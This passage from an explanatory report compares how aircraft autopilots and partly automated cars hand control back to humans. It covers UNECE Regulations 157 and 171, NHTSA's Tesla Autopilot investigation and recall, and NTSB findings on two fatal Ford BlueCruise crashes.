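In the second design, the autopilot never disconnects. The pilot supervises and uses a lever to set how far the autopilot should stay from the limits of the controls. Staying further from the limits leaves more reserve for the next problem, but the aircraft follows its intended path less closely.

Ten people from the first experiment tried this on a simulated F-16 fighter whose controls lost 80% and later 85% of their effectiveness. The combination kept more control in reserve and followed the path better than autopilots working alone. Results were best when it also used an estimate of how serious the fault was. The pilot is meant to supply this estimate, but in the experiment the computer supplied one with a fixed error, so the test did not show that people could make the estimate under pressure.

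This design has no disconnection to announce, but the pilot has to understand one more setting and its effect on the aircraft. The participants had learned suitable values in training, and a display showed them the remaining margin throughout.

#### A pilot on the ground

Controlling a drone remotely adds a delay between the pilot and the aircraft. Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, considered a drone that meets another aircraft when a round trip over its radio link can take 0.2 to 10 seconds. Their program calculates how long the drone can safely wait for the pilot's instruction before its own system takes evasive action. If the instruction arrives in time, the program chooses a safe manoeuvre as close as possible to the one the pilot intended.

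In 10,000 simulated encounters, the program increased the use of pilot commands by about 16% without causing a near collision. In 84% of cases, the drone carried out the command as the pilot preferred. The simulations did not test whether a person on the ground would know who had control. A disconnection alarm sent over the same link would also arrive late.

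## How do partly automated cars tell the driver that control has passed back?

Partly automated cars use dashboard symbols, sounds and vibrations to tell the driver to take control, and some slow to a stop if the driver does not respond. The meaning of these alerts depends on the type of system. An assistance system steers and controls the car's speed while the driver must supervise it constantly, whereas an automated system does the driving and must alert the driver to take over when it reaches its limits.

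The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that many countries apply, although the United States does not, including Regulation 171 on driver assistance and Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. According to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), only an automated system may let the driver disengage from driving. The driver stays responsible while using an assistance system, so no legal handover happens when it switches off. But the car is left unsteered if the system stops steering while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

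### Seconds instead of minutes

A cruising airliner has miles of air beneath it. The captain of the Air France A340 therefore had time to discover that the autopilot was off. A car can leave its lane in a couple of seconds:

time to leave the lane = gap to the line ÷ (speed × sin(angle))

A car 6 feet wide, centred in a 12-foot lane, has 3 feet on each side. At 70 mph, or about 103 feet per second, a car angled 1 degree from the lane's direction starts to cross the lane line after about 1.7 seconds. By the end of the three seconds that the FAA allows a pilot in cruise to start correcting an upset, the car would be partly in the next lane.

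The pilots of Comair 3272 had lost control within two seconds of the disconnection alarm. Aircraft rarely have so little time, but any car on a motorway is a few seconds from the next lane or the vehicle ahead, so an alarm that starts only after the automated steering has stopped will often be too late. Either the car has to keep driving while it signals the driver to take over, as under Regulation 157, or the driver has to be paying attention already, as under Regulation 171.

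### Regulation 157: the car asks first

The original Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021 and covered highway driving at up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The revised version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, came into force in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the revision as raising the top speed to 130 km/h and adding provisions for changing lanes. While an automated lane keeping system is on, it "performs the driving task instead of the driver", according to *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a page by the British approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency.

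When the car needs the driver to take back control, it issues a transition demand. UNECE requires the car to switch off anything unrelated to driving on its built-in displays, such as a film, when it issues the demand. The demand must become more insistent within four seconds. The driver has at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it slows to a stop. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately.

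In ten seconds, a car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, and it has to drive that distance safely without help. The car can plan ahead for a motorway exit, but it has to react by itself if something falls onto the road.

This is close to the handover that Geiselman and his colleagues proposed for aircraft. If the driver does not respond, however, a car can stop, which an aircraft in flight cannot do.

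Stopping is not always safe, however. A car standing in a motorway lane is itself a hazard.

### Regulation 171: the car checks on the driver

Most alerts under Regulation 171 come while the assistance is still working. They tell drivers to put their hands back on the wheel or their eyes back on the road. Above 10 km/h, the 2024 text sets these latest times, counted from when the driver looks away or lets go:

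| Alert or action | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds |
| Order to take control | 13 seconds | No separate deadline |
| The car begins to stop | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds |

Manufacturers can skip stages or start with a stronger warning. At 130 km/h, a car would travel 650 metres in the 18 seconds before it had to begin to stop. A car that can change lanes on its own or with the driver's confirmation must be able to move to a slower or emergency lane on a highway, where possible and safe. After more than one such stop, the driver must not be able to turn the system on again until the car is restarted.

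The regulation's "direct control alert", which tells the driver to take control, is the alert most like the aircraft alarm. It must include a visual warning and at least one other kind, and it ends only when the driver has taken over the steering, or the steering and speed, without assistance. This is a stricter requirement than for the aircraft alarm, which the pilot can silence by pressing a button.

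| | Aircraft disconnection alarm | Regulation 157 | Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The autopilot has disconnected | The car needs the driver to take over | The driver has looked away or let go |
| What ends it | A button press or re-engagement | The driver takes over | The driver's hands, eyes or control inputs, depending on the alert |
| If nobody responds | The alarm continues, and nobody may be flying | The car stops | The car stops |

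#### When the assistance itself drops out

Regulation 171 is less strict about an assistance system that stops working. If the system detects that it has exceeded its limits, it must notify the driver immediately and end its help in a way the driver can control. The manufacturer chooses whether to use a light, a sound or a vibration. If the whole system fails, the car must give at least a visual warning. If the system reaches its limits and the car starts to drift over a lane marking without any steering from the driver, the car must add a sound or vibration.

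An aircraft must signal an autopilot disconnection with both a light and a sound. Regulation 171 can require less of cars because it is written for an attentive driver, much as the FAA's 1968 circular was written for an attentive pilot. Unlike the circular, it requires the car to check that the driver is watching.

The regulation also explicitly addresses mode confusion. Manufacturers must have strategies to ensure mode awareness, and the controls and displays must not cause drivers to confuse the assistance with other systems in the car. If a car has both assistance and automation, their status displays must be clearly different, because a driver who mistakes assistance for automation may stop watching the road.

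These rules are changing. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a UN working party endorsed amendments that would allow hands-off driving on motorways and let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. ETSC, a European road safety group, called the technology risky. In April, GlobalAutoRegs (2026) listed a further proposal to let cars omit requests to hold the wheel on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. Without those requests, the car has to rely much more on tracking the driver's eyes.

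### Tesla: steering off, cruise control on

Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which controls its speed. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed and, on a straight road, could still seem to be steering itself.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found 111 crashes in which drivers appeared to have cancelled Autosteer by accident or without knowing it. In 43 of the 55 it studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

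The change resembled the loss of altitude hold on Eastern 401, but that crew had almost five minutes to notice it.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, attributes 467 crashes to the way drivers used Autopilot, including these 111. In 211 of the 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. All 13 fatal crashes that the agency recorded were in this group, and none were override crashes.

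The rest were mostly slides on wet or slippery roads. NHTSA inferred drivers' beliefs from their steering and the car's data, so it could not always be sure whether a driver thought Autosteer was on or was just not paying attention.

Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested instead suspended lane centring when the driver steered, then resumed it automatically. A small correction therefore doesn't leave the driver without steering assistance. The mode changes more often, but the changes match what the driver is doing.

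Regulation 171 similarly allows the system to stay active as long as the driver's input takes priority. The driver must be able to override the steering with no more than 50 newtons (about 11 pounds) of force, less than half the FAA's 25-pound example for aircraft. When a driver switches the assistance off, the car must not change automatically to another system that keeps it moving or steering. But the clause on steering overrides has no such ban, so it would not clearly rule out Tesla's arrangement.

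#### The recall

Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023, after meetings with NHTSA. The company said its controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing the system. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the recall's software update had five parts, and the first addressed mode confusion.

A Tesla software update added an option to turn on Autopilot with one pull instead of two. With this option, overriding the steering also switches off the cruise control. The car then slows down, which is meant to tell drivers that they have to steer. They can feel this without looking at the dashboard, and the lower speed gives them slightly more time to react. But the option was off by default in cars that received the update, and drivers could turn it on or off, even while driving.

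The other parts included larger warnings on some models, more monitoring just after a driver turned on Autopilot, and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists mode confusion among the inquiry's subjects. An early count found 20 crashes in updated cars, of which five (25%) involved accidental steering overrides, compared with 24% of the 467 earlier crashes. The numbers are too small to show whether the update helped, and neither share accounts for distance driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage and for the number of cars with the single-pull option turned on, which would allow a better comparison.

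NHTSA also tested a car with its cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. It raised a further concern that Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring.

By 28 January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, or nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure is for software installations and doesn't show how many drivers chose the option meant to prevent mode confusion.

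### Ford BlueCruise: nothing to announce

Ford's BlueCruise has a hands-required mode and, on certain mapped highways, a hands-free mode. The dashboard shows a different symbol for each. Drivers must watch the road in both modes. If a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph, the car automatically switches to hands-required mode.

Two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free mode, hit stationary vehicles in early 2024, killing three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found no sign that the driver or the car had braked or steered before impact in either crash. BlueCruise stayed on throughout, so no handover alert was due. When the Ford was travelling at more than 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control would not slow for a vehicle it had never detected moving, and the owner's manual did not mention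 this.

#### Brief glances at the road

In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, the driver was travelling at about 75 mph and following directions to a charging station. He was probably looking at the navigation screen. Ford's camera warned him to look back at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, his eyes moved like this:

| Where he looked | Seconds |
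|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Centre screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Centre screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The warning timer ran for five seconds and restarted whenever the driver looked at the road for 0.2 seconds, so the system counted him as attentive although he had looked away for four of the last five seconds. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

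Regulation 171 also sets 0.2 seconds as the shortest glance that can count as looking back, but requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away. To earn a top rating from Euro NCAP, a European safety rating programme, a car must warn a driver who looks away for a total of ten seconds in any 30, and the count restarts only after a two-second look at the road. The San Antonio driver would have triggered that warning, but it is less certain that he would have responded, since he had already received two warnings in the last half minute.

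He had responded quickly to two other alerts on the same trip. Each time BlueCruise changed from hands-free to hands-required mode and told him to hold the wheel, sensors detected his hands within two seconds. It is easy to check that a driver is holding the wheel and looking up, but he can do both without noticing the car stopped ahead.

#### A phone in the line of sight

The driver in Philadelphia on 3 March 2024 was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB concluded that she failed to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distracted, probably by her phone. Ford's camera system recorded her as looking through the windshield for the last five seconds before the crash.

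The investigators tested this in another Mach-E. They copied the position of her seat and arms and had a man look at markers around the windshield and at a phone held on top of the steering wheel. The system recorded that he was looking at the road whether he held the phone upright or sideways. This test of one driver in one car shows that the system could make this mistake, but not how often it does.

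#### Status of the investigations

On 31 March 2026, the NTSB issued six new recommendations. It asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that counts repeated short glances and can distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone. It asked Ford to make similar changes and to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. The NTSB cannot compel either to act. NHTSA's defects office has also opened an investigation, according to the trade publication WardsAuto.

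### How drivers behave with assistance on

In several studies reviewed by the NTSB, drivers on real roads were more likely to use phones or other devices, and looked away from the road for longer, when using assistance than when driving manually. Reagan and colleagues reported in 2025 that drivers did this considerably more with newer systems that steered for longer without interruption than with older systems from the same manufacturer. In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), owners of cars from three manufacturers thought it was safer to do other things while using assistance than while driving manually.

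Better automation may therefore make a takeover harder by giving drivers less reason to watch. An alternative is for the driver and the system to share the steering. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that drivers were more engaged under this arrangement, although the car kept less precisely to the centre of its lane. The approach resembles the haptic shared control that Abbink and colleagues had proposed.

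These studies show where drivers' attention goes, but not how long they take to regain control. NHTSA's records of Tesla crashes give some indication of that time. For 109 frontal crashes, the agency worked out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before the crash.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
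| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In a set of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Most had time to see the hazard, so reaction speed was probably not the main problem. Like aircraft accident records, these crash records leave out drivers who took over in time.

### What carries over from aviation

Alerting people through more than one sense, warning them before the system disengages and checking that they have taken over all work in cars as well as aircraft. In some respects cars can go further, by tracking the driver's eyes, requiring more than a button press as proof of a takeover and stopping if the driver doesn't respond. Manufacturers can also fix a faulty alert in two million cars with an over-the-air update, whereas airlines had 24 months to modify the A300-600R's computers after the crash at Nagoya.

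Fast updates also have a drawback, because a car may warn its driver at different moments after an overnight update, while pilots can learn one alarm and expect it to stay the same.

#### Training and a second person

Airline pilots practise responding to an autopilot disconnection, and a colleague can notice what they miss. UNECE acknowledged in the introduction to Regulation 171 that no rule could guarantee that drivers read or understood the instructions. A car's alert should therefore make sense to someone without training. The message "Put your hands on the wheel" is better than a symbol whose meaning the driver has to remember.

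A camera can detect that the driver has looked away, which is part of a co-pilot's job. As UNECE also acknowledged, it cannot detect whether a driver who faces the road is thinking about the road. It can trigger a stop, but it cannot take the controls as a co-pilot can to fly a go-around.

#### Approval and self-certification

Under Regulation 171, authorities examine the manufacturer's safety case and test the car on a track and on public roads before approving it, much as a regulator has to approve an airliner's flight guidance system before the aircraft enters service. The manufacturer then has to monitor the car in use.

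In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, but no federal standard covers driver monitoring in partly automated cars. NHTSA can act on a defect, but usually only after crashes have revealed it. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop a monitoring standard with SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE showed little interest, according to NHTSA, which told the NTSB in 2025 that it could develop the standards alone.

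#### Many designs and few records

Airline pilots train on each aircraft type before flying it, but a driver can rent an unfamiliar car and take it onto a motorway within minutes, without learning whether a nudge on the wheel cancels the automated steering or only pauses it. Consumer Reports and the IIHS both rate partly automated driving systems but have scored some of the same cars differently. The introduction to Regulation 171 calls for a common international standard for messages, modes and ways of overriding the system, which would help drivers who change cars.

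Investigators also know less about car crashes than about plane crashes. Flight recorders let the BEA reconstruct the last minutes of Air France 447 almost second by second. In the San Antonio crash, the main BlueCruise module recorded nothing, for reasons the NTSB could not determine. Ford learned of the crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum. In 2025, NHTSA dropped a plan to consider requiring cars to record more data about partial automation, and the NTSB has now recommended that NHTSA require this.
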